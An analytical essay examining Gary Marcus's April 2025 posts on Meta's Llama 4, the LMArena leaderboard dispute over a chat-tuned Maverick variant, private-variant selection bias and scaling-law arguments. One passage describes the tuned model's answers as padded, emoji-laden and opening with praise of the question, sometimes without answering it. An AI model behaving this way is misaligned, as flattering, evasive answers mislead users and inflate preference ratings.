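# Gary Marcus on Meta's Llama 4 and the LMArena benchmark controversy

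## What did Gary Marcus say about Llama 4 in April 2025?

Meta released Llama 4, a family of AI models, on Saturday 5 April 2025. Many early users thought the models performed worse than Meta's published scores implied, and an anonymous post accused the company of cheating on its tests. An argument also broke out over LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. Within two days, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had cited the release in two posts in his Substack newsletter. He took Llama 4 as evidence that building ever larger models no longer brought worthwhile gains, and that companies were using doubtful test results to hide this.

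Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University who founded a machine learning company and sold it to Uber. Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, an interview for the magazine Communications of the ACM, introduced him as one of the best-known sceptics of generative AI. In 1998 he trained small neural networks to reproduce binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. Even numbers in binary end in 0, so the networks had never had to produce a 1 in the last place. They reproduced some new even numbers but failed on odd ones. Marcus concluded that such systems are good at filling in between examples and poor at going beyond them, and he told Hoffmann that today's systems still fail on problems far enough from their training data.

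### Scaling, benchmarks and reasoning models

A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network trained to predict text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict each next token in a huge general dataset. Shorter stages then train it to be an assistant that follows instructions and holds a conversation.

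Scaling means improving models by increasing their size, training data and computing power. The case for it rests largely on 2020 work by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who found that prediction error fell along smooth curves as those quantities grew. The curves were power laws, meaning that each doubling of a resource cut the error by roughly the same small percentage. This made big training runs easier to justify, because a company could forecast a model's error before paying to train it. In one sense, returns were diminishing from the start, since each doubling costs twice as much as the one before and brings no greater percentage improvement. Someone who announces diminishing returns might therefore mean that error no longer falls as the curve predicts, or that it still does but no longer brings useful abilities with it, which is a different claim and needs different evidence.

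Companies advertise progress with benchmarks, which are standard tests with a scoring rule. A benchmark score is a poor measure of a model's ability if the model has already seen the questions. Researchers call it test contamination when test questions or answers are in the training data, whether by accident or on purpose. Benchmark gaming is a broader term for any way of raising a score without a matching improvement in the released model.

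Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training rewards the ones that succeed. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first well-known example. A reasoning model can beat a larger model that lacks this training, so people can easily confuse the claim that bigger pretraining runs have stopped helping with the claim that something else now helps more.

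### What Meta released

Meta described three models in its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). Developers could download Scout and Maverick that day. Behemoth was still in training, and Meta only previewed it.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Experts | Status on 5 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 16 | Downloadable |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 128 | Downloadable |
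| Behemoth | 288 billion | Nearly 2 trillion | 16 | Preview only |

A later set of technical notes, *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), lists the same sizes for Scout and Maverick. Their active and total parameter counts differ because they use a design called mixture of experts. In Maverick's expert layers, each token passes through one shared block of the network and one of 128 specialised blocks. The computer has to hold all 400 billion parameters in memory but uses only 17 billion of them on any one token, so running the model takes less computation than its full size suggests. The training data contained more than 30 trillion tokens, over twice as many as Llama 3's. Meta also trained Maverick partly to imitate Behemoth's outputs, a technique called distillation.

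Meta claimed that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks, and matched the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 on reasoning and coding with less than half the active parameters. It also said that Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once, and that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Meta advertised an LMArena rating of 1417, which it credited to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. This Experimental Maverick differed from the Public Maverick that developers could download, and LMArena soon complained in a statement, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

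None of the released models was a reasoning model. heise online reported in *Llama 4* that Meta planned to launch a separate Llama 4 Reasoning model soon.

### The two posts

Marcus published *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason* (2025) on 6 April. The date follows from his mention of a mathematics essay he had co-written "yesterday", which Mind Matters dates to 5 April in *Hype despite ongoing failure to build human-like AI = “scandal”* (2025). Most of the post covers news other than Llama 4 that Marcus thought supported his views, including mathematics tests, Sam Altman's 2023 dismissal from OpenAI, and the suspicion that a chatbot had helped write the US tariff plan. At the bottom, Marcus says he is looking for investors in alternative approaches to AI, which is relevant because a day later he criticised commentators for taking their forecasts from people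 with vested interests.

*Deep Learning, Deep Scandal*, from 7 April, addresses Llama 4 directly. Marcus was fairly relaxed about the failure itself, which he saw as a failed experiment and a normal part of science. The scandal, in his view, was that Meta might have cheated to cover it up. He also described a "secondary scandal" involving commentators, naming Kevin Roose, Casey Newton and Tyler Cowen. He said they had asked no hard questions about contaminated tests and had not let the industry's repeated disappointments affect their timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the breadth of human ability.

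Marcus passed on an accusation about test data in training. The text of neither post mentions LMArena, the 1417 rating or Experimental Maverick. Other people raised the LMArena issue, which was separate and less serious. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* (2025) quotes an 8 April post by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, reporting that the LMArena model's answers were not close to those of the released model.

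Between them the posts contain seven claims that a reader can check one at a time.

1. Llama 4 fell short of expectations. Marcus cited media reports that Meta had delayed the model because it disappointed the company, and he pointed to the reaction of early users. The Letter Two, in *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, Open-Weight Multimodal Models* (2025), also mentioned a report of several delays after Llama 4 missed Meta's own benchmark targets. Meta's expectations and the public's are separate things, and Marcus had some evidence on each.

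2. Scaling up model size and data had stopped paying. Marcus put this at different strengths. On 6 April Marcus wrote that scaling had "run out". On 7 April deep learning was only reaching diminishing results, which leaves room for smaller gains, and he added that size and data alone do not predict performance. For the strong version he leaned on Andrei Burkov, a machine learning author, who had written on X that 30 trillion tokens and 2 trillion parameters could not lift a non-reasoning model above smaller reasoning models. But the model with 2 trillion parameters was Behemoth, which nobody outside Meta could use yet. The models that had let people down were Maverick, about a fifth of that size, and the smaller Scout.

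3. Every major lab had failed to reach "GPT-5 level". OpenAI had named its best result GPT-4.5 and postponed GPT-5. Marcus added Google, Anthropic and Grok 3, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, without giving a test score for any of them.

4. LLMs still could not reason reliably. Marcus quoted a study by Mahdavi and colleagues, who found that models fell well short on Olympiad-level mathematics and often could not tell correct reasoning from clearly flawed solutions. When a model did reach the right final answer, it had often got there by pattern recognition or a shortcut. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had just made a similar point from the USA Mathematical Olympiad of 19–20 March. As Mind Matters recounts, researchers gave the problems to six models within hours of the contest, so leaked answers were very unlikely, and experts graded the proofs. No model scored above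 5%. This is the best evidence in either post. It isn't evidence about Llama 4, though, which was not among the six. All six were reasoning models, the very kind that Burkov had held up as the better product.

5. Meta may have blended test data into Llama 4's training. The source was an anonymous post in Chinese that had reached Reddit. Its writer claimed to have resigned from Meta over the affair and to have asked for their name to come off the technical report. Marcus found the rumour plausible and wrote that he could not vouch for it. He then offered two facts in support: the general disappointment with the model, and the departure of Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, which the anonymous writer had also mentioned. Neither helps much. A weak model disappoints people whether or not anyone cheated. And Pineau had announced her departure on 1 April, according to FastML's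 *Llama 4 smells bad* (2025), so anyone writing after the release could have known about it. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied the allegation outright.

6. Companies were using doubtful practices to hide the slowdown. Here Marcus widened the charge from Meta to the whole industry. He listed an article by Alex Reisner in The Atlantic on chatbots and benchmark cheating, the Olympiad results, the "dodgy circumstances" around OpenAI's o3 model and a benchmark called FrontierMath, and an essay on the forum LessWrong whose writer thought recent progress mostly hollow. These are decent reasons to distrust published scores. Concealment is a claim about motive, and contamination can happen by accident. Marcus did hedge: the companies "appear to be making dodgy choices".

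7. Similar models, no lasting lead for any company, a price war and modest profits would follow. Marcus had forecast all this in March 2024 and now wrote that it had arrived. Meta's own sales pitch fits him in part, since the company presented Maverick as level with a competitor and cheap to run. He also took the fall in Nvidia's share price, down by a third since January, as a possible sign that the investment bubble was deflating. But in the same post he blamed the US tariff plan for devastating the global economy, so the chipmaker's shares had another obvious reason to fall.

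### Where the claims came from

Almost none of this was new. Marcus had made the argument about scaling in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a 2022 article in the science magazine Nautilus. He argued that Kaplan's curves measured how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as understanding them. He also said the curves were not laws but observations that might stop holding, like Moore's law, the long trend of improvement in computer chips. He thought deep learning was "perhaps already approaching" diminishing returns, because researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere had seen larger models falter on measures such as truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He proposed combining neural networks with explicit rules, programs or other symbolic tools, an approach now called neurosymbolic AI.

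The essay's forecast of an imminent wall was badly timed. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, and Marcus himself described it as vastly better than GPT-3 in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, published in April 2024. There he moved the wall to a later date and this time plotted some data. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy had jumped from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again to GPT-4, then barely moved with GPT-4 Turbo. Because a score close to 100% has little room to improve, Marcus also looked at the New York Times puzzle Connections, on which models were still far from a perfect score, and found another modest gain after GPT-4. That is reasonable evidence of a slowdown on those two tests, but it covers only thirteen months, all before o1.

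Marcus had made the commercial forecasts the month before. In *It's been a big year, GPT-4! Ten birthday observations*, he wrote that OpenAI had no huge "moat" (an advantage that rivals can't easily copy) and that price wars were likely. On 10 March 2024 he tweeted seven predictions for the year. He expected seven to ten models at GPT-4's level, no massive advance, price wars, very little moat for anyone, no robust cure for hallucinations (false statements that LLMs make up), modest lasting adoption by companies, and modest profits split among the seven to ten. His April 2025 remarks about GPT-5 and profits mostly restate that list.

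By November 2024 Marcus considered the scaling argument won, and titled a post *CONFIRMED*. His evidence was second-hand. The investor Marc Andreessen had said on a podcast that he thought adding chips no longer produced more intelligence, and a trade journalist had reported that OpenAI's next model, Orion, showed slowing improvement. Marcus defined scaling in the post as adding data and computing power "without making fundamental architectural changes". Under this definition, it isn't clear whether the progress of reasoning models counts for scaling or against it, because they keep much the same architecture but put more computing power into a different kind of training.

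In his February 2025 Fortune commentary, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus wrote that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI after roughly half a trillion dollars of investment. That claim is easier to defend than those in his April posts, because models can keep improving for years without becoming AGI.

Marcus did not define "GPT-5 level" in either April post, but in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, from around New Year, he explained it as "a huge, across the board quantum leap forward as judged by community consensus". He named no benchmark, threshold or particular community. Because the leap had to be "across the board", a model that was superb at mathematics and code but only somewhat better at everything else would not qualify. Marcus expected models of exactly that sort, and gave o1 as an example. He made high-confidence predictions of continued reasoning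 errors and modest profits, a medium-confidence prediction of convergence on similar models, and a low-confidence prediction that no GPT-5-level model would appear in 2025. On 6 April he wrote that all 25 predictions still seemed to be on track.

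## Did Meta game the LMArena leaderboard?

Meta did game the leaderboard. It advertised the rating of a chat-tuned model that nobody could download, and the downloadable version ranked far lower. Meta did disclose the difference, though barely, and it broke no explicit rule. Marcus also passed on a rumour about test data, which is a separate accusation with much weaker evidence.

### How votes become a score

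The obvious way to rank models from LMArena's votes would be by the share each one wins, but then a model that mostly met weak opponents would look better than it is. LMArena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method from 1952 that people also use to rank players in sports and video games. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical audit of the site, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) set out how it works. Each model has a rating R, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their ratings. On the usual scale the formula is:

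$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If two models are rated 1417 and 1317, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. Dividing 1 by 1.56 gives 0.64, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its comparisons. A model with a 10-point lead should win only about 51%.

LMArena works backwards from the recorded votes to find the ratings that make those votes most likely. Two models don't have to be compared directly. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the method infers that A would beat C. The ratings measure how often people preferred a model's answers, and people can prefer an answer without checking whether it's right.

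### Second place, then 32nd

Experimental Maverick's score of 1417 put it second on the leaderboard, above GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Researchers then noticed that Meta's documentation described the version it entered as "optimized for conversationality". *The Llama 4 Herd* had only called this version experimental, without explaining further. Willison told The Verge that the ranking had really impressed him and that he regretted not reading the small print. He called the score "completely worthless to me" because he couldn't use the model that had earned it.

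Two days after the release, LMArena complained in a statement, which Willison reproduced, that Meta's reading of the site's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena promised to tighten the policy, said it would add Public Maverick to the leaderboard, and published more than 2,000 of Experimental Maverick's battles with their prompts, answers and votes. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". The Verge pointed out that entering such a variant wasn't explicitly against the rules. The advertisement was still misleading, but LMArena's rules were part of the problem.

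The public version of Maverick ranked 32nd, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025) took the figure from a post on X dated 11 April. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) gave the same rank the next day, with its own screenshot of the leaderboard.

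The thirty-place drop somewhat exaggerates the difference in performance. The Decoder noted that the score differences between models were often marginal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which many people used every day. Other companies probably tuned their models for the voters too. FastML observed that about half the models on the leaderboard had labels such as "experimental" or "preview", so users of those companies' products may not have been getting exactly what the voters had rated. People rarely complained about this when the released model was good.

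Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, more or less confirmed the explanation a few weeks later. In a podcast interview that Willison quoted on 1 May, Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" for the team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had no such tuning. He was criticizing the leaderboard, and fairly, but Meta had put the leaderboard score in the opening summary of its announcement.

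### What the voters liked

The published battles show the effects of the tuning. Experimental Maverick's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its opponents', with frequent emoticons, The Decoder reported. One reader, commenting on a post by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, struggled to find an answer that didn't open by praising the question. In an example from the data-labelling company Surge AI, a user asked what time it was, and the model replied with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis but didn't answer the question.

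In Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, the reporter read through the battles and was baffled that users consistently preferred Llama 4's replies, which were wordy and often incorrect. This is one person's impression, and the article doesn't count the errors. Surge AI examined 500 votes from across the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them, about the rate expected if the votes were coin flips. But Surge AI sells the careful human rating that it thinks LMArena lacks, so its figure deserves some suspicion.

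LMArena has better data on the question. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran the site, had already found that the ranking changed after a correction for length and formatting, called style control. Style control adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry calculation as another possible explanation for each vote, so a model gets less credit for wins that its style alone would predict. With style control on, Experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth, according to The Decoder.

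In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and tone. LMArena used a Gemini model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and then estimated how much each feature affected votes. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.24, compared with 0.03 for headers. The number of emojis, which had annoyed critics, hardly mattered after accounting for length and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the win rate expected from a 100-point lead. Because the study is observational, some of this advantage may exist because the more cheerful models were also better. Experimental Maverick was among the models that dropped after the full correction.

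But fifth place is still far above 32nd, so length and formatting, at least as LMArena measures them, don't seem to explain the whole gap between the two Mavericks. Tone may explain some of the rest. The tuned version may also really have been better at conversation, in which case Meta chose to release the less likeable model.

### Twenty-seven private entries

At the end of April, Singh and colleagues made the wider charge that LMArena let a few favoured companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Their data covered 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 companies, from January 2024 to April 2025. LMArena removes private models from the data it releases, so the team collected another 5,800 battles from the site in early 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private models to Meta, all in the month before Llama 4's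 release, and 10 to Google. A separate leaderboard for image tasks had another 16 from Meta.

Asking a model who made it is an unreliable way to identify its developer, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* acknowledges that it may have misattributed some models. But when Arena, as LMArena is now called, published a reply disputing six of the paper's claims, it did not dispute the count of 27 Meta variants. Private testing was also fairly ordinary. LMArena has counted more than 300 pre-release tests in all, which makes Meta a heavy user of a common service. The abstract of the paper's conference version no longer names Meta, but it refers to one provider, evidently Meta, that tested 27 variants before making a model public in second place.

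Testing many variants raises the published score even if all of them are equally good. Suppose a company enters ten copies of the same model. Their true ratings are identical, but each copy meets different voters and different prompts, so the measured scores scatter. If the company publishes the highest, it is partly publishing luck. In the paper's notation, with $\hat{\beta}_k$ as the measured skill of variant k:

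$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\hat{\beta}_1, \dots, \hat{\beta}_N)] > \mathbb{E}[\hat{\beta}_k]$$

This holds whenever there are at least two variants and their scores vary. The Bradley-Terry method assumes that a model's votes are a fair sample of its performance, and selecting the highest-scoring variant afterwards breaks that assumption.

To test the effect on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with error ranges of about 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. Arena, which gives the lower score as 1054, objected that the error ranges overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That's correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can choose which score to keep can exploit noise. If those are 95% ranges, the standard error is about 10 points. The best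 of 27 equal models should score about two standard errors above their true rating, so a company could gain about 20 points this way without improving anything.

The team also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097. Part of that gap could be a real difference in quality.

The paper's headline estimate of the benefit is less convincing. Its May 2025 text contains two conflicting estimates: testing 10 variants adds about 100 points to the best score, and testing 20 adds about 50. Both can't be right, since testing more variants should never help less. The conference abstract gives no figure for the gain. Arena's more basic objection is that the figures come from a simulation in which the researchers chose how much the variants differed, and that this choice determines the answer. The arithmetic behind this objection seems right to me.

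 The simulation shows that the bias exists and says little about its size on the real site.

Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. A rough check gives a similar figure. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal models should score roughly 14 points too high. An 11-point advantage means winning 51.6% of comparisons instead of 50%. That is a small effect, though it can move a model a few places on a crowded leaderboard. If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena also planned to mark its score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release. This rule would have covered Meta, which tested 27.

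Fresh votes correct for luck, but they would not have corrected Experimental Maverick's score, because Meta had deliberately made that model different from the public one. More votes would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the experimental model. LMArena's other defence, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was that "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly", but three weeks earlier it had published a score of 1417 for a model that Meta had not released. Willison himself objected that the assurance ignored cherry-picking, since a company can test dozens of models and release whichever scored highest.

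A company can also train on the kind of prompts that LMArena's users write. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions judged by an LLM, so the result doesn't carry over directly to human votes. The experiment shows that this kind of specialisation is possible, but not whether Meta did it.

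Both sides had something at stake. Several of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models was appearing in fewer battles than its competitors. Arena denied any favouritism and said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025.

### The rumour about test data

The anonymous post that Marcus repeated is about how Meta trained Llama 4. The LMArena results can't confirm or refute it, because users there write their own questions. The post appeared on 1Point3Acres, a forum popular with Chinese people in North America, according to Beebom. In the English translation that FastML reprinted, the writer says that Meta's leadership "suggested blending test sets from various benchmarks" into post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, to meet targets by an end-of-April deadline.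 The writer implies that Meta acted on this suggestion but never quite says so, and names no benchmark that anyone could check.

Al-Dahle's denial was less ambiguous: "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality users had noticed to hosting services that didn't yet have Llama 4 working properly. His denial is weak evidence, since an executive has an obvious motive to deny cheating, but so is the accusation, which was anonymous and came without documents.

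Further details count against Marcus's reading of Joelle Pineau's departure as corroboration. FastML reports that Pineau planned to stay until 30 May. She had led Meta's Fundamental AI Research group since 2023, while Al-Dahle ran the generative AI division. The claim that she left over benchmark cheating comes only from the same anonymous post, so her departure can't corroborate the post.

An earlier case makes contamination believable. According to Beebom, Susan Zhang, a former Meta researcher, had pointed to a study that found more than half of the test samples from key benchmarks in Llama 1's pretraining data. But that contamination may have been accidental, while the anonymous writer alleged something deliberate, at a later stage of training and in a different model.

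### What Yann LeCun said

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes his explanation that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

LeCun's statement fits what LMArena and Zuckerberg had already said, and it may go further. The only special version Meta had disclosed was the one for LMArena. If it also used different versions for other tests in its announcement, such as mathematics and coding, readers had no way of knowing, and that would be more serious than the LMArena entry. LeCun's plural "benchmarks" suggests that Meta did this but does not establish it, because he could have meant one version for LMArena and another for everything else. He also did not say that Meta had trained on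 test questions, which is a different practice from switching models between tests.

LeCun did not lead the Llama 4 team. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's LLM work since the first Llama. He was leaving to start a company built on a different approach, and he considers LLMs a dead end on the way to superintelligence. He was senior enough to have heard what happened, but he also had reasons to describe it harshly. Someone who ran the evaluations would have to say which version of the model produced each of Meta's published scores.

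## Did Llama 4 show that scaling had reached diminishing returns?

Llama 4 did not show that scaling had reached diminishing returns. Its weakness is much better evidence about Meta than about scaling. The downloadable models were trained with far less computing power than Meta's largest model from the year before, so they were a poor test of whether scaling up works. Other companies also already had better models. Marcus had a stronger argument from OpenAI's GPT-4.5, though it supports a narrower conclusion than the one he drew.

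### What "diminishing returns" can mean

The phrase has at least three meanings in this argument. In the mildest, each tenfold increase in compute (the computing power that goes into training) buys a smaller absolute gain than the last. Kaplan's scaling laws always implied this. With an exponent of 0.05, the value that *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* uses for Kaplan's curve, the law is:

$$L(C) = a \, C^{-0.05}$$

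Here C is compute, a is a constant, and L is the reducible prediction error, the part that more training can remove. Ten times the compute multiplies L by 10^−0.05, or 0.891, so the error falls by about 11%. Successive tenfold increases lower an error of 1.00 to 0.89, then 0.79, then 0.71, and the gains shrink from 0.11 to 0.10 to 0.09. Halving the error takes about a million times the compute. A later DeepMind study, known as Chinchilla, fitted a steeper curve and added a floor of 1.69 that no amount of compute removes.

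Gains in ability can shrink too. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate for AI-written computer programs from about 65% to about 75%. By the same figures, a billion-dollar model would reach only about 80%, and a trillion-dollar one 90%. People had already beaten those rates by finding cleverer ways to use existing models. All of this was publicly known by April 2025, and Llama 4's disappointing performance adds no further evidence of diminishing returns.

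Marcus needed a stronger claim. One candidate is that large models do worse than scaling laws predict, which is how Gwern defines diminishing returns in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*. Marcus claimed this in *A new AI scaling law shell game*, writing that recent large models "aren't as powerful as the putative laws were predicting". The other is that improvements stop mattering to users. Marcus made this complaint too, telling Newport in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* that he heard few companies describe 2025 models as much more useful than 2024 ones.

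### Meta published no test of the law

To demonstrate a shortfall, researchers would train a series of small models with the same architecture and data mix, measure each model's error on text excluded from training, and fit a curve to the results. They would then train the big model the same way and check whether its error was above the extended curve. Meta published parameter counts, token counts, GPU-hours and benchmark scores for Llama 4, but not prediction error against compute, so outsiders couldn't run this check.

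They could estimate how much compute Meta had used with the usual rule of thumb, which is six times the active parameters times the training tokens. Meta gave the figure of 30 trillion tokens when describing Behemoth's training. *The Llama 4 Herd*, the 2026 technical notes, gives about 22 trillion for Maverick and 40 trillion for Scout.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (operations) |
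|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |

So Maverick used about a sixteenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024. By Meta's own scores, the base version of Maverick, before any assistant training, did slightly better than the older model on MMLU (85.5 against 85.2) and clearly better on the mathematics test MATH (61.2 against 53.5). It did worse on TyDiQA, a multilingual test. If Meta reported those scores honestly, it had become much more efficient. The estimate leaves out the compute used for Behemoth, which helped to train Maverick, so the true saving was smaller. Either way, Maverick was trained with relatively little compute, and its failure to impress is weak evidence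 of what a model trained with much more would do.

A commenter on *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, a round-up of early tests and reactions, made the same point in April 2025. The commenter put GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at around 3 × 10²⁶ operations, over a hundred times Maverick's total and nearly six times Behemoth's. The companies behind those three models don't publish their compute, so these figures are educated guesses, but modest errors wouldn't close such a wide gap.

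Scout is a reasonable example of diminishing returns in the mild sense. Meta trained it on almost twice as many tokens as Maverick, but it still scored lower on nearly every benchmark. Scout has the same number of active parameters as Maverick but only about a quarter as many in total, and training a small model on more and more text eventually improves it very little.

### How the downloadable models did

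Independent testers found a mediocre pair of models with one severe weakness.

| Test | Public Maverick | Scout | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, first version | 49 | 36 | DeepSeek V3: 53 |
| Vals AI average accuracy | 67.0% | 61.5% | DeepSeek V3: 74.7% |
| Fiction.live, 120,000 tokens | 28.1% | 15.6% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 90.6% |

The first row combines seven standard tests. The Decoder reported that Maverick scored one point below GPT-4o and above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at a price up to ten times lower than GPT-4o's. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the index, soon changed how it marked multiple-choice answers, which raised Scout from 36 to 43 but Maverick only from 49 to 50. Small gaps on this index therefore shouldn't count for much, since a change in marking moved one model's score by seven points.

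The gap was wider in Vals AI's *Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout evaluated on all benchmarks!* (2025). Maverick ranked near the top on several public benchmarks, placing fifth of 27 models on the science test GPQA Diamond, but its average was almost eight points below DeepSeek V3's. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, Maverick scored 4.38% and Scout 0.5%. Both scored zero on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

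Llama 4 did especially poorly on long documents. Fiction.live tests models with questions about layered stories, which require them to follow changes over time and separate what a character knows from what the reader knows. Maverick did no better than the older Llama 3.3 70B. Scout, which Meta advertised as handling 10 million tokens, answered fewer than one in six questions correctly at 120,000 tokens.

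If Llama 4 had hit a general limit on scaling, other companies should have hit it at about the same level, but they hadn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead might come from its reasoning training, but DeepSeek V3 was a non-reasoning mixture-of-experts model like Maverick. The commenter estimated that DeepSeek V3 used about twice Maverick's compute, which could account for a little of its lead. Scout used roughly as much compute as DeepSeek V3 and finished 13 points behind it on the Vals AI average. Something about Meta's models was worse than the state of the art allowed. There could still be a limit above the best models of that spring, but Llama 4 was too far below them to be evidence of it.

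### The best case for Marcus

GPT-4.5 is far better evidence of diminishing returns than Llama 4. OpenAI released it on 27 February 2025 after deliberately scaling up pretraining, using perhaps ten times the compute of GPT-4. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) said in its headline that the model's capabilities already lagged competitors'. GPT-4.5 did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost about a fiftieth as much, and a month and a half after the release OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.5. *GPT-4.5*, in the newsletter Interconnects, concluded that scaling pretraining alone would not bring the same level of breakthroughs as before.

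Meta had also not finished Behemoth in time for the launch, so Marcus could point to two of the richest companies in the industry struggling with their largest models. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* transcribes and annotates a discussion of that model's training run, in which a member of OpenAI's staff said that the company had become "much more data bound", whereas earlier models had mainly lacked compute.

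But the same discussion includes a claim that test loss, the prediction error on unseen text, still scaled predictably. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told Kantrowitz that GPT-4.5 was proof "that we can continue the scaling paradigm". Chen was selling the model, so an outside check is more useful. The blogger tmychow did one in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, fitting a trend between pretraining compute and benchmark scores for eight Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. When extended to GPT-4.5's estimated compute, the trend predicted that model's scores or slightly underestimated them.

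That check is imperfect because it relies on an estimate of OpenAI's compute and because techniques improved in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. A reader also objected that later training stages affect benchmark scores, so a clean comparison would need the untuned base models. Still, it is closer to a test of the scaling law than anything in Marcus's posts, and it found no shortfall. GPT-4.5 disappointed people because OpenAI and others had meanwhile found much cheaper ways to get similar or better results. Marcus could fairly say that a bigger pretraining run had become poor value, but that doesn't show that the scaling laws had failed.

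Marcus also cited Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, whom he praised for "breaking ranks". In a November 2024 keynote, Nadella (2024) did ask whether the industry had hit a wall, and he said that scaling laws were empirical observations, not laws of physics. But he asked the question while describing a debate among other people. Right after the passage Marcus quoted, Nadella said that a new scaling law was emerging, based on the computing power used while a model answers, and gave o1 as an example. Marcus knew about this, because he had attacked the idea in *A new AI scaling law shell game*. Leaving it out in April made Nadella sound much more pessimistic than he had been.

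### What Burkov actually claimed

Marcus dropped another qualification when he borrowed from Burkov. In a fuller statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 6 April, Burkov argued that GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 had shown that if a model is not trained to reason with reinforcement learning, "increasing its size no longer provides benefits". This is advice about how to train a model. It is compatible with fast progress in reasoning models, and even with larger reasoning models beating smaller ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* predicted that combination, with pretraining providing a stronger base for reasoning.

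Marcus's "Scaling has run out" is not limited to non-reasoning models. A reader would take it to mean that the whole approach was close to exhausted, but Burkov's evidence was that one kind of LLM had overtaken another. Burkov shares the blame, since he mentions non-reasoning models in one sentence of the post Marcus quoted and then declares flatly that "Model and data size scaling are over."

Burkov made another point that helps Marcus more. Reinforcement learning needs some way to score an answer, and he thought this confined it to mathematics, logic, code and, more recently, factual questions that a model can answer by searching. If so, progress would be uneven, and businesses outside those areas would have little to fear from general-purpose models. Llama 4 is not evidence for or against this forecast.

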